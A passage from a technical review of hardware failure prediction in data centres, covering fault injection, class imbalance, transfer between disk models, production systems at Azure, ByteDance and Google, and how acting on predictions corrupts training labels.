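Fault injection provides exact labels because the experimenters know which fault they introduced and when it became active. A repair ticket may arrive days late and list the wrong cause. Experimenters can also repeat the same fault under different workloads, which operators cannot do with natural failures.

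However, the failures do not occur at their natural rate. In the Linux training data, 18% of all runs failed. Dória and Campos define the false-alarm rate as the share of fault-free runs with an alarm. If 0.9% of ten-minute runs had one, each server would raise about 1.3 false alarms per day. In the earlier hypothetical fleet, where 100 of 100,000 machines fail each week, only about one alarm in 10,000 would then be genuine. The 0.9% may instead be a share of seconds, because a rate that low requires more than 100 fault-free runs and the training program had only 43. In that case, each healthy server would be in a state of alarm for about 13 minutes a day.

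Ten-minute runs are also too short to capture slow wear. On the 504-GPU cluster, one GPU's memory declined over several weeks, and most failed Backblaze drives had shown a warning for more than a month.

Experimenters can inject only faults they have thought of and have tools for. *A Machine Learning Approach to Online Fault Classification in HPC Systems* (2020) notes that some tools handle only specific low-level faults. All three Linux programs ran with the same injection method, kernel version and hardware, so the detection rates of 91% and 94% apply to familiar faults under new workloads. The study did not test the detector on natural failures.

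An operator can still inject a known fault to estimate the model's recall for it, then measure false alarms on the live fleet, where healthy machines are plentiful.

### A small share of failures or a small number?

Dória and Campos warn that predictors get significantly worse when failures make up less than 5% of the data. They cite *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Log-based Failure Prediction* (Hadadi, Dawes and colleagues, 2023), which gives a different condition. Hadadi and colleagues generated 1,080 artificial datasets from models of three real systems' logs, each dataset containing between 200 and 50,000 log sequences. They wrote 18 patterns of log messages by hand and defined every sequence that matched one as a failure.

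The best neural network had an average F1 of 0.96, but this dropped to about 0.52 on datasets with at most 350 sequences and at most 7.5% failures. A dataset of 200 sequences with 5% failures has only ten failures, and about six are left for training after the researchers set some aside for tuning and testing. A dataset of 50,000 sequences with the same percentage has 2,500 failures. F1 stayed very close to 1 on all datasets with at least 5,000 sequences, so the number of failures seems to matter more than their share.

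These conditions were easy because the test failures matched the same handwritten patterns as the training failures. The network also processed each log up to the failure. On the one real dataset, 876 sequences from the cloud software OpenStack, F1 was 0.97. However, the last message came on average only 1.9 seconds before the failure. Failures also made up 21% of that dataset, so the result does not show how the network would perform in a fleet where 0.1% of machines fail each week.

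### Borrowing failures from other disks

A new disk model has no failure history when it enters service, so an operator may want to start with a predictor trained on another disk model. Mahdisoltani, Stefanovici and Schroeder (2017), in *Improving Storage System Reliability with Proactive Error Prediction*, tested this on two Backblaze disk models from different manufacturers. Their random forests predicted whether a disk would develop new bad sectors within a week.

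Forests trained and tested on the same disk model caught 70% to 90% of errors, with false alarms in 2% of healthy weeks. A forest trained on Hitachi disks was less accurate on Seagate disks, but still useful. Forests trained on two types of solid-state drive in Google's data centres also worked on a third, even though error rates differed widely between the types.

The loss from switching disk models may be smaller than it looked. The researchers apparently did not split their data by date, so leakage may have raised the scores for training and testing on the same disk model. It could not have raised the transfer scores in the same way, because the training and test data came from different disk models.

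Mahdisoltani and colleagues wanted to decide when to scan a disk for bad sectors more often, a use in which a false alarm causes only some extra reading. In their simulations, doubling the scan speed after a warning found errors 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, while the disks spent only 2% of the time in fast mode. Most of this benefit remained when the predictor was trained on the other manufacturer's disks. The researchers consider the same false-alarm rates too high for replacing disks, and they did not test whether the forests could predict whole-disk failures.

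Whole-disk failure is a harder test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) worked with the Chinese internet company Tencent on rare disk models in *Minority disk failure prediction based on transfer learning in large data centers*. *StreamDFP*, an extended paper by Han, Lee and colleagues on the daily-learning system described earlier, tested transfer on four rare models in Backblaze's fleet. The smallest group had 222 disks and 79 failures.

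StreamDFP trains one predictor on a common disk model and another on the rare one, then combines their predictions:

combined score = [θ/(1 + θ)] × common-model score + [1/(1 + θ)] × rare-model score

The common-model predictor's weight, θ, starts at 1, so both predictors count equally at first. θ shrinks slightly each time that predictor is wrong about a rare disk's daily reading. For the group of 222 disks, about 250 mistakes would halve θ and cut the common model's share of the score from 50% to 33%. After 1,000 mistakes, its share would be about 6%. This protects the operator if the common model predicts poorly for rare disks.

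Han and colleagues replayed the records day by day, so they tested on real failures that came after the training data. The largest gain in F1 from transfer was between 3.1% and 7.9%, depending on the disk model. Adapting to drift helped more, with largest gains of 14% to 52% when transfer was already in use. An operator with few failures may therefore gain more from keeping a predictor up to date than from borrowing data.

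Han and colleagues transferred predictors only between disks from the same manufacturer, because those disks usually report similar SMART attributes. One rare disk model lacked three attributes, so they removed those three from the common disk model's training data.

Transfer is most likely to help when the counters mean the same thing on both devices and the parts fail in the same way. It can do harm when the failure mechanism changes, as it did between two generations of Intel servers. Setting a new threshold on healthy devices, as Dória and Campos did for each new program, limits false alarms but cannot show how many failures the borrowed predictor misses.

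### Pretrained models for rare outages

The borrowed data used to train a pretrained time-series model may not even concern computer failures. TimesFM, for example, was trained on search trends, Wikipedia page views and artificial series. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) tested whether the first version of TimesFM could forecast outages of machine-learning services with billions of users.

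The records covered seven years. Yim used the first year for training and validation, and forecast the number of outages one month ahead for the other six. TimesFM's average error was 1.3% lower than that of the best moving average, which predicts the mean of the previous six months. In the final two years, when the number of outages varied less, the error of a nine-month moving average was 13% lower than TimesFM's.

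TimesFM did better when Yim separated the outages by cause. Many of the series for individual causes were zero in most months, with occasional spikes. Over five years, the best moving average had an average error 20% higher than TimesFM's, but in the last two years the moving average was more accurate for four of the eight causes. Further training on the company's outages lowered TimesFM's average error by less than 0.02%.

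Yim also forecast twelve months of outages caused by experiments. A moving average overestimated the total by 2%, and TimesFM underestimated it by 9%.

These were real outages, and the forecasts preceded them. Yim compared several look-back periods on the test years, so the best results may be slightly optimistic. The task also differs from failure prediction, since a monthly count does not identify the machine that will fail. A monthly forecast could help with planning staff and spare parts, or provide an expected failure rate for adjusting alarm thresholds.

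### Copying and reweighting failures

Oversampling copies the rare failures in the training data, while reweighting gives each one more weight. For many algorithms, the two have the same effect. If an operator includes each of ten failures 100 times, the training set has 1,000 failing examples but still covers only ten distinct failures.

Copying the failures can help an algorithm that would otherwise ignore so few examples. A decision tree that needs at least 20 examples in each final group cannot isolate ten failures, but it can isolate 1,000 copies of them. It may then memorise those ten disks. Hadadi and colleagues copied failures until they made up half of each training set, and F1 in the smallest datasets was still about 0.52.

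Some researchers generate new examples instead. *Data-level hybrid strategy selection for disk fault prediction model* (2023) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial disk records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A search algorithm then chooses how many artificial records to add. The paper reports better accuracy with several types of classifier. Artificial records can fill gaps between known failures, but they contain no evidence about kinds of failure absent from the real data. To measure the benefit, operators would have to test the model on later, real failures at their natural rate.

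StreamDFP labels the readings from a failed disk's last 20 days as failing, which adds separate examples of failure instead of copies. Han and colleagues found that this improved accuracy in most of their replays, although the replays used later failures.

Copying or reweighting failures also inflates the model's scores, so an operator who counts each failure 100 times needs to apply Elkan's correction by dividing the predicted odds of failure by 100.

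## Results from predictors in production

Replays and experiments measure how well a predictor recognises failures, but not whether its warnings help. Reports from live systems provide some evidence on this, and the fullest public one comes from Microsoft. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that began predicting server failures across the Azure cloud in June 2019 and also chooses how to respond to each warning.

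### How Narya responds to a warning

Narya predicts failures with 51 rules written by specialists and an ensemble of decision trees. One rule flags a server if its processor reports two internal errors within 30 days. The ensemble scores every server once an hour, using more than 2,000 features. The rules catch clear signs of trouble, while the ensemble combines weaker signs over a longer period and gives a median warning of 2.4 days. Its prediction horizon is seven days because the researchers found no significant difference between failing and healthy servers more than a week before a failure.

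Before Narya, Azure treated all servers with a predicted failure alike. It blocked new virtual machines, moved the existing ones if it could, waited seven days, forced off any that remained and sent the server for repair. If the server was healthy, the forced move interrupted customers for nothing. Narya instead compares several responses in randomised experiments:

1. Engineers list the possible responses to one type of warning. In some experiments, one of them is to do nothing.
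2. A formula based on the server's ID assigns each flagged server to a response at random. A server that triggers the same warning again gets the same response, because its condition at the two times is probably related.
3. Narya counts later interruptions to virtual machines on that server and on the servers that received its virtual machines. The count starts at the decision, so a slow response gets no credit for the time before it takes effect.
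4. Once one response has caused significantly fewer interruptions, Narya uses it for all servers with that warning.

The completed experiments took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Two other experiments produced no winner. For some warnings, Narya uses a bandit algorithm, which assigns more servers to the response that has worked best recently but keeps trying the others.

The do-nothing group shows what happens to flagged servers when nobody intervenes. In one case from before a response was in place, the model gave a server a 70% chance of failing. The server crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline for over an hour. Jeffrey He's *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* describes a case where Azure did respond. Narya flagged a server 23 hours before it failed, and Azure moved nine virtual machines off it, but the 15 still on it had to reboot. Event-level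 scoring would count both cases as correct predictions.

### What Narya saved and what it missed

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with what the earlier fixed policy would have produced. Always choosing the best of the tested responses would have reduced them by 35%. Both figures cover only interruptions from the hardware faults that Narya targets, so the effect on all interruptions was smaller.

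The old policy also acted on predictions, so most of the 26% probably came from better responses rather than better predictions. The experiments include only flagged servers, so a server whose failure Narya misses is in neither the treated group nor the do-nothing group.

Levy and colleagues report precision and recall separately, at 79.5% and 50.7%. For every 100 failures of the types it covers, Narya flagged about 51 and missed 49, and it also raised about 13 false alarms. The definitions behind these figures affect what they mean:

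- Recall covers only fault types that have a rule or model. If Azure has no predictor for a type of fault, those failures do not count as misses. Software failures are also outside Narya's scope.
- A flagged server that fails from the suspected fault counts as a hit even if the warning came too late to move anything.
- Hits include servers that Azure took out of service in time and then found to be faulty. The paper defines the denominator as the number of host failures, without stating whether it includes these averted ones. Suppose Narya predicts 20 failures that happen, averts 30 and misses 50. Recall is 50%, but dividing the 50 hits by only the 70 actual failures would give 71%.

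A flagged server counts as a false alarm if it doesn't fail and diagnosis finds no fault, although it might have failed if Azure had not intervened.

### A disk warning with too little time

One of Narya's rules uses the Windows event E11, which reports a disk-controller error. Engineers examined past cases in which a server logged this event, was running virtual machines and had no other warning. Of these servers, 85% failed within seven days, most within a few hours. The engineers expected this to be enough time to move some of the virtual machines.

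A live experiment with two groups began on 25 July 2019. In one group, Azure blocked new virtual machines on the flagged server, tried to move existing ones and then sent the server for diagnosis. In the other, it took no action. The early results showed no significant benefit. Few virtual machines could be moved, mostly because the server failed too quickly or the disk was already too damaged.

The experiment continued until 12 December, and by then the treated group had significantly fewer reboots. The response prevented about 28% of the interruptions linked to this warning. Most of the benefit came from blocking new virtual machines. Short-lived virtual machines already running on a server finished before it failed, and no new ones took their place. Blocking also kept a server that failed repeatedly from interrupting new customers each time.

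In January 2020, the engineers tried another response, which restarts the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines. It had worked in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 production servers where they tried it, because the servers did not meet the conditions for a safe restart.

A replay would have given the E11 rule a precision of 85% regardless of the response to its predictions. To predict how useful the rule would be, the engineers would have had to compare the lead times with the time needed to move virtual machines off a server with a failing disk. Across the whole system, Azure successfully moved an average of 5.6 virtual machines from each server predicted to fail, but only three when the lead time was short.

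### Changes that broke a rule or reversed a result

In June and July 2020, Azure installed a major firmware fix. One of Narya's rules then began flagging many more servers, including ones that were unlikely to fail soon. An automatic check for unusual behaviour detected the problem.

Narya's main performance figure, its estimated savings, jumped in July although the rule had become worse. The estimate compares Narya with the old policy, which did a lot of harm when it acted on false alarms, so more false alarms made Narya look better. Levy and colleagues published a corrected figure that assumes engineers would have repaired the old policy too.

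The same firmware fix also resolved a driver fault that Narya had been predicting successfully. With fewer of those failures to prevent, the corrected savings fell in July and August. An operator who tracked only savings could have mistaken the false alarms for an improvement and the more reliable hardware for a decline.

In another experiment, starting in January 2020, Narya compared two responses to a warning about slow disk access: doing nothing, or blocking new virtual machines and moving the existing ones. Doing nothing seemed slightly better at first, but in late March the active response became consistently better, for reasons the researchers do not know. The bandit algorithm adapted because it always assigned a minimum share of servers to each response. The researchers estimate that adapting reduced interruptions by between 3.7% and 13.9% compared with keeping either response throughout.

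These comparisons can be noisy. On 25 April, a chain of failures caused 106 interruptions on one server in the do-nothing group, which noticeably shifted the algorithm's choices. Results also arrive late, because Narya has to observe each server for 10 to 30 days after a decision.

Narya also had input faults. Another team changed the format of several important operating-system signals, and Narya did not handle the new format until its monitoring raised an alert and engineers patched it. Levy and colleagues now monitor every stage from inputs to responses, and check customers' support tickets for harm that the interruption count leaves out.

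### Azure's successor system

Microsoft replaced this arrangement in 2024 with Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which combines prediction, mitigation and repair. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime and raising the bar* that the new system reduced the overall number of reboots by a further 36% or more. It mainly covers solid-state drives (SSDs) and other important hardware, plus some software faults. Its bandit algorithm can take the circumstances of each case into account.

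The announcement does not give the starting level, the period, the method of comparison, precision or recall. Compounding the 36% with Narya's 26%, for a total reduction of about 53%, is not justified because Narya's figure covers only certain hardware faults, while the new one covers reboots overall.

*The Telemetry Feature of Vertically Integrated High Resilience (VIHR) SSDs* (Ozturk, 2024), a talk on drives in Azure, reports that about 43% of SSD failures were input/output errors or timeouts. In 33%, the drive's firmware had halted or the drive had stopped working. Only 10% involved a drive health attribute crossing its limit, so a predictor that relied on those limits alone would miss most failures.

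Ozturk also separates repairs into reactive ones, made after a fault has affected customers, and proactive ones, which prevent that effect. The proactive share of all repairs is a practical substitute for recall because it falls when more failures reach customers. But it overstates recall if staff replace healthy drives and count those as prevented failures. With 50 proactive and 50 reactive repairs, the share is 50%. If ten of the proactive repairs were on healthy drives, Azure would have caught only 40 of 90 failures, or 44%.

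### Falcon's results by fault type

In *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used four months of records from ByteDance's data centres to predict GPU failures up to a day ahead. They ranked the test cases by score and measured precision among the top 2%, a measure that ignores every failure ranked below the cut-off. Precision fell by 29% to 43% within six days after training, depending on the model. Combining models and retraining on recent data raised average precision from 46% to 84%.

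Sun and colleagues built the company's newer predictor, Falcon, and tested it on whole failures. They trained a separate model for each of four GPU faults, each with its own score threshold, persistence rule and cooldown. The paper reports only ratios, so the counts below are the smallest that match them.

| Fault | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
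| Temperature too high | 12 of 15 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 55% to 93% |
| Unknown power error | 7 of 10 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 40% to 89% |
| Failure to replace faulty memory rows | 11 of 26 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 26% to 61% |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 10% to 70% |

Together, the four models caught about 32 of 57 failures and raised 40 false alarms. The ranking of the fault types is uncertain because there were so few failures. Catching one more uncorrected-error failure would have raised recall for that fault from 0.33 to 0.50.

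The test covers the easier part of the problem. Sun and colleagues chose these four faults because the faults had enough earlier telemetry and plausible warning signs. They left out other types of repair ticket, including the software faults that made up 46% of all tickets, so failures without warning signs hardly affect the results.

In the same test, the version of Liu and colleagues' older predictor that Sun and colleagues used for comparison caught only about five of the 57 failures. It lacked some of the original inputs, such as the driver version and the GPU's location and age. A published precision of 84% may therefore not carry over to a fleet with different telemetry.

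Two predictors can have almost the same F1 and still suit different operators. For failures to replace memory rows, a simple recurrent neural network had an F1 of 0.495 and Falcon had 0.500. The network caught 23 of 26 failures with about 44 false alarms, while Falcon caught 11 with seven. Falcon's median warning was 22 hours, and the network's was less than three. An operator who only needs to save a checkpoint might prefer the network, but one who has to empty a server might prefer Falcon's longer warning.

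### Why operators favour precision

In production, ByteDance used Falcon for only one of the four faults, the failure to replace memory rows. The team set the threshold to maximize precision while keeping recall above a minimum. It retrains the model on a rolling 100-day window and deploys a new version only if its precision on recent data is high enough. In one month, engineers confirmed 40 of 50 alerts, a precision of 80% with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

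The case for this approach is that each false alarm at ByteDance triggers the same job moves, tests and inspection as a real fault. At Azure, false alarms reduce available capacity, and the company limits how many flagged servers it closes to new customers at once. Staff may also stop trusting a predictor that often sends them to healthy machines.

How much precision is worth depends on the job. Suppose that a false alarm takes a healthy eight-GPU server out of use for a day, at a cost of 192 GPU-hours, and that a missed failure stops a job for 40 minutes. A faulty server needs repair in either case, so the earlier rule for false-alarm and miss costs gives these thresholds:

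| GPUs in the job | Cost of a missed failure | Act if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 43 GPU-hours | 82% |
| 1,024 | 683 GPU-hours | 22% |
| 10,000 | 6,667 GPU-hours | 3% |

A single threshold for a whole cluster cannot suit both jobs, because one strict enough for the small job would miss many failures worth preventing on the largest one.

When a large training job has a fault, ByteDance isolates suspect machines quickly instead of first finding the exact fault, because a long search could leave thousands of GPUs idle. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes this system and reports that up to 97% of the time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs went to productive training.

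A less disruptive first response also makes false alarms more acceptable. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that looks for slow servers in training clusters, and reports a false-alarm rate of 12.4% and a miss rate of 7.8%, each measured on 1,000 cases. If 1% of a cluster's servers were slow, only about 7% of the flagged servers would be slow. The system can work with such low precision because its first steps are light and reversible, and it checks a server's health again before doing anything more drastic.

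### How high precision hides misses

The number of failures that month is confidential, so the 40 confirmed alerts are compatible with very different results:

| Actual failures in the month | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The alert log would be the same in all three cases. The production model's stricter threshold would put its recall below 0.42 if the model were otherwise identical to the one in the offline test, but it also had different features and newer training data.

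Precision can stay high while the predictor gets worse. Suppose a driver update removes one of two warning signs, and Falcon's monthly alerts drop from 50 to 25. Engineers confirm 20 of the 25, so precision is still 0.8, and staff have less work. Unless somebody counts the failures that had no alert, the hardware seems to be failing less often. The precision requirement would not stop a retrained model with the same weakness from going live. The minimum recall requirement might stop it, but only if the recent data contain enough correctly labelled failures to measure recall.

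### Google's experience with repairs

HardwareDx, the Google model that identifies which part of a broken machine needs repair, has some of the best field evidence of any such system. It runs after monitoring has taken a machine offline and tests have found a fault, so it does not predict failures, and its results do not show how many faults the monitoring missed.

Wen and colleagues compared the new model with Google's existing diagnostic system, which uses many hundreds of hand-written rules. They randomly assigned the new model to half of the machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and to 20% of those with one type of TPU, Google's own AI chip. Average repair time fell by 18.3% in the GPU group, based on only 225 repairs (95% interval about 3% to 33%), and by 16.1% in the TPU group, based on 2,567 repairs (95% interval about 11% to 21%).

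These gains are much smaller than the model's offline scores might suggest. The model classified parts as faulty or healthy with over 95% precision and recall, but a better diagnosis shortens only part of a repair. The tests take many hours, and waiting for a technician takes even longer.

Several of the project's difficulties also apply to failure predictors. Repair records do not always identify the faulty part. If a technician unplugs and reconnects three parts at once and the machine recovers, nobody knows which one caused the fault. Wen and colleagues therefore had experts review thousands of cases, which took many months for each type of machine.

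They also could not replay the old rules on past cases, because engineers constantly update the rules and the complete earlier versions can no longer be run. For one historical comparison, they instead used the recommendations the rules had made at the time of each repair. Operators who want to compare a new predictor with old rules may have the same problem, unless they save every version of the rules or run both systems side by side.

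New hardware was harder to diagnose. When NVIDIA's H200 machines became generally available, HardwareDx's diagnoses were correct in 72% of test cases, compared with 60% for the rules. A version trained four months later reached 94%. Low accuracy on new machines can be hard to see in a fleet-wide average, because there are few of them at first.

The model also depended heavily on the named symptoms that the tests report. Without them, F1 on one TPU platform fell from 0.97 to 0.35. On the H100 machines, where other telemetry carried much of the same information, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. A fault in the symptom feed would therefore worsen predictions far more on the TPU platform. Operators can likewise remove inputs from a failure predictor and measure the change in F1 to decide which inputs need the closest monitoring.

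### What companies choose to publish

Live experiments can measure the effect of a response, how long it takes and how much it harms healthy machines. They also expose the predictor to changes that researchers would not think to simulate, such as the firmware fix at Azure. But outsiders see only the results a company decides to release. Wen and colleagues, for example, could not publish their data for security and confidentiality reasons, so nobody else can check the analysis.

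Successful cases are easier to publish than misses. Microsoft's *Predictive and Intelligent Spares Management (PRISM)* describes a model that predicts which spare parts a data centre will need. Microsoft says a two-month pilot helped prevent more than 60 potential outages. The account does not state how many outages the model failed to predict or how many parts staff moved unnecessarily, so the 60 could be nearly all of the relevant outages or a small minority.

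Other reports describe improvements without numbers. Microsoft's *Meet Brain* (2026), which introduces a system that assesses the current health of Azure's services, says only that precision has improved significantly. It also acknowledges that Microsoft still sometimes learns about a problem from a customer before its own systems detect it, a rare public admission of misses.

The share of jobs that fail is harder to distort because it includes failures caused by faulty servers that a predictor missed. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta looked for "lemon nodes", servers that cause repeated job failures. One signal was the number of jobs whose users had chosen to avoid a server. The method identified 40 faulty servers with more than 85% accuracy, and the share of jobs on 512 or more GPUs that failed dropped from 14% to 4%. Other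 improvements to the clusters may have contributed to the drop.

A company can publish recall and still keep its failure counts confidential. Sun and colleagues could not report recall alongside their 40 confirmed alerts, because readers could have used the two figures to calculate the total number of failures. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting precision and recall as percentages, without the counts. A company can do the same for each fault type, and add the share of failures that no predictor covers, without revealing how often its hardware fails.

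## How acting on predictions corrupts the labels

Once an operator has moved the work off a server that a predictor flagged, nobody can find out whether the server would have failed. Li and colleagues at Microsoft call such a server an uncertain positive. Moving the work can also change the outcome, because a server that would have crashed under load may keep running without it. To retrain the model, engineers still have to label the server, which means deciding whether the alert was correct.

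### One hundred alerts without an outcome

Suppose that 160 servers in a fleet would fail this month if nobody intervened. A predictor raises 100 alerts with a precision of 80%, so it catches 80 of these servers, misses the other 80 and flags 20 healthy ones. The operator mitigates all 100 in time, and none of them fails. There are three simple ways to label them for retraining:

| Label for the 100 flagged servers | Failure examples in the training data | Problem |
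|---|---|---|
| All failed | 180 | 20 of them are false |
| All healthy | 80 | 80 real warning patterns count as healthy |
| Left out | 80 | Every example is a failure the old model missed |

Labelling all 100 servers as failures makes 11% of the failure examples false. These errors do more harm than random ones because they fall on the 20 healthy servers whose readings the old model misclassified. The new model learns the same mistake, and its own false alarms enter the training data a month later.

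Labelling all 100 mitigated servers as healthy trains the new model to ignore 80 real warning patterns. Staff then stop mitigating servers with those patterns, the servers fail, and the patterns return to the training data with correct labels, so the predictor could alternate between good and bad versions. Leaving the mitigated servers out of the training data avoids false labels but removes the clearest examples of failure.

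Doctors face the same problem with risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that predicts blood clots partly from high blood pressure. Doctors treat patients with high scores, and the treatment prevents some clots. A model refitted to those patients' records then underestimates the danger of high blood pressure. If a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, repeated updates could settle on a score of about 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the patient needs.

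### Prevented failures look like false alarms

Mitigation distorts measured precision and recall as well as the training data. In the next table, each of the same 100 alerts counts as correct only if the server later fails.

| Predicted failures that mitigation prevents | Flagged servers that still fail | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 40% | 33% |
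| 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The predictor is equally good in all three rows, but it would appear to get worse if an operator made migration faster. The operator might then switch it off when it was most useful.

Counting every mitigated server as a prevented failure has the opposite fault. Precision is then always 100%, and recall is 100/180, or 56%. If the predictor raised another 300 false alarms, measured recall would rise to 83%, even though it would catch no more failures.

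Real systems use both conventions. The hits that Azure reports for Narya include mitigated servers with a confirmed fault, but in Narya's training labels, Levy and colleagues count as failures only those that affected customers and that diagnosis then traced to hardware. A server that Azure emptied in time has no such failure, so the most successful predictions would supply no failure labels.

Backblaze's failure records include drives that staff removed as a precaution, so a model tested on those records gets credit for agreeing with the staff's predictions. Amer and Long caution that anyone applying these failure rates elsewhere must consider the operator's replacement policy.

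### Retraining on a model's own predictions

Li and colleagues measured what happens when a model learns from its own alerts. They divided three sets of records into five equal periods:

| Data | Length of each period | Records per period | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba disks | Two months | Over 8,000 | 17 measurements over 30 days |
| Backblaze disks | One month | About 16,000 | 38 measurements over 30 days |
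| Azure servers | One week | Over 100,000 | 23 measurements over 48 hours |

The first model learned from the true labels in period 1 and made predictions for period 2. Before each later period, the researchers retrained the model on the period that had just ended. If the previous model had flagged a disk or server, they used that prediction as its label. They did this with four types of neural network and averaged the results.

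The study measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On Azure, F1 fell from 78.2% in period 2 to 57.5% in period 5, even though the model had new data every week. It fell by 13.8 percentage points on the Alibaba disks and 8.3 points on the Backblaze disks. The conference version, *Can We Trust Auto-Mitigation?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024), reports a decline of about 9%, which is close only to the Backblaze result.

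### Bad labels or ordinary drift?

Hardware and workloads also changed during these periods, so a fall in F1 does not prove that the labels caused it. Comparing the study's results with those of models that received the true label for every case can help separate the two causes.

| Data | Change in F1, own predictions as labels | Change in F1, true labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | −13.8 points | +1.8 points | 15.5 points |
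| Backblaze | −8.3 points | +0.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Azure | −20.8 points | −5.9 points | 14.9 points |

Both versions faced the same changes in hardware and workload, so on Azure, bad labels seem to account for about 15 of the 21 points, and drift or differences between the weeks for the other six. On the disk records, F1 did not fall with true labels.

This agrees with the time-ordered replays in which retraining usually helped. Those replays used the recorded outcome of every disk and job, regardless of what the model had predicted, so they correspond to the true-label column. But Li and colleagues did not test a model that was never updated, so their results cannot show whether an operator with corrupted labels should stop retraining.

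The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its published recalls are consistent with roughly 130 to 530 failures in each test period. With 161 failures, a recall of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The paper also omits precision and recall for the models that learned from their own predictions, so readers cannot tell whether those models missed more failures or raised more false alarms.

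The disk tests hid the outcomes of flagged disks but could not change what happened to them, so they measure the effect of wrong labels but not the effect of mitigation on later telemetry. The Azure test ran for five weeks in July and August 2022 and used A/B testing, which compares randomly assigned groups, to obtain true outcomes. The paper does not explain how this revealed what would have happened to mitigated servers. Its Azure results also contain errors, such as a model with a precision of 88%, a recall of 87% and an F1 of 75%, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall.

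### How Uptake handles uncertain labels

Li and colleagues propose a method called Uptake, which counts each uncertain positive partly as a failure and partly as healthy. It changes only the loss, the penalty that a model tries to minimise during training:

loss = π × ℓ(confirmed failures + uncertain positives, labelled failed) + (1 − π) × ℓ(confirmed healthy cases + uncertain positives, labelled healthy)

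Here ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and π is the estimated share of uncertain positives that are real failures. The researchers set π to the first model's precision on validation data from period 1. The first term penalises low scores for confirmed failures, the second penalises high scores for healthy cases, and both terms include the uncertain positives.

If π is 0.8 and the model gives an uncertain server a score of *q*, the standard penalty is

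−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.8, so training pulls the score towards 0.8 instead of 0 or 1. The 100 alerts in the example then correctly count as 80 failures and 20 healthy servers in total, but the model still has no information about which 20 were healthy.

The study compares Uptake with two baselines. One uses true labels, which an operator would not have, and serves as an upper limit. The other leaves out all uncertain positives and trains on the certain cases from every earlier period. Average F1 in periods 3 to 5 was as follows:

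| Data | True labels | Uptake | Uncertain positives left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 49.2% | 45.3% | 36.6% |
| Backblaze | 74.3% | 70.2% | 58.9% |
| Azure | 72.5% | 69.3% | 62.2% |

Uptake scored 7 to 11 points higher than leaving the cases out and came within about 4 points of the upper limit. The paper's introduction reports smaller gains of 4 to 5 points over the best baseline and mentions three baselines, while the results list only two. The missing one was probably retraining on the model's own predictions. If so, even that beat leaving the cases out by about 2 to 7 points.

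Leaving out the uncertain labels works badly because a good predictor makes most failure labels uncertain. In the Backblaze data, only 19% of the failure labels remained certain. Between periods 2 and 5, recall fell from 85% to 44%, while precision rose from 62% to 82%.

Some of Uptake's advantage may have other causes. The baseline that leaves cases out trains on both older and recent data, while Uptake appears to use only the latest period. Uptake also gives failures more weight than healthy cases whenever π is above one half, which makes the model more likely to raise alerts. In the last Backblaze period, Uptake had 80% recall and 60% precision, compared with 71% and 75% for the model with true labels. Lowering the alert threshold might have achieved part of the gain in recall.

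Li and colleagues report that F1 changed little when they varied π from 0 to 1. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives healthy cases no weight when π is 1 and failures no weight when π is 0. Microsoft now uses Uptake in Azure and says it reduced mitigation and improved availability, but gives no figures.

Uptake also depends on π, an estimate of precision that can go out of date. If precision drops from 80% to 50% and π stays at 0.8, the method treats too many healthy servers as failures. To update π, the operator needs true labels for some recent alerts.

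### Diagnosing the hardware

The least disruptive way to get such labels is to test each server after its work has moved elsewhere, and ByteDance's Falcon depends on this. Sun and colleagues take their training labels from fault tickets, but a server that leaves service early may never produce the predicted ticket. Because the model retrains on recent data, its training set soon includes servers that its alerts removed. Engineers' diagnoses can supply the missing labels, although ByteDance's two-day limit for confirming an alert may cause a slower fault to be labelled a false alarm.

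A diagnosis shows whether a fault is present, which is not quite the same as whether the server would have failed within the prediction horizon. Some faults also appear only under a particular load. Suppose that tests detect 90% of the real faults among the 100 flagged servers and wrongly find a fault in 5% of the healthy ones. They would report 73 faults: 72 real and one false. An operator who knows the tests' error rates can correct the total:

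real share = (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80

This recovers the predictor's precision, which could serve as π in Uptake. It does not correct the individual labels, so eight faulty servers would still return to service labeled healthy. The operator can estimate the detection rate by running the same tests on servers that have recently crashed, though those faults may be easier to find.

Shortcuts in the repair process can also create labels without a diagnosis. *Guard* describes a training cluster where staff test suspect servers in several stages. If a server enters this process three times within a week, staff mark it for replacement without completing the tests. This is a sensible way to save time, but the record shows only that the server was repeatedly suspected. If engineers use that record as a failure label, the detector's own alerts partly serve as evidence that they were correct.

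### Learning from past actions

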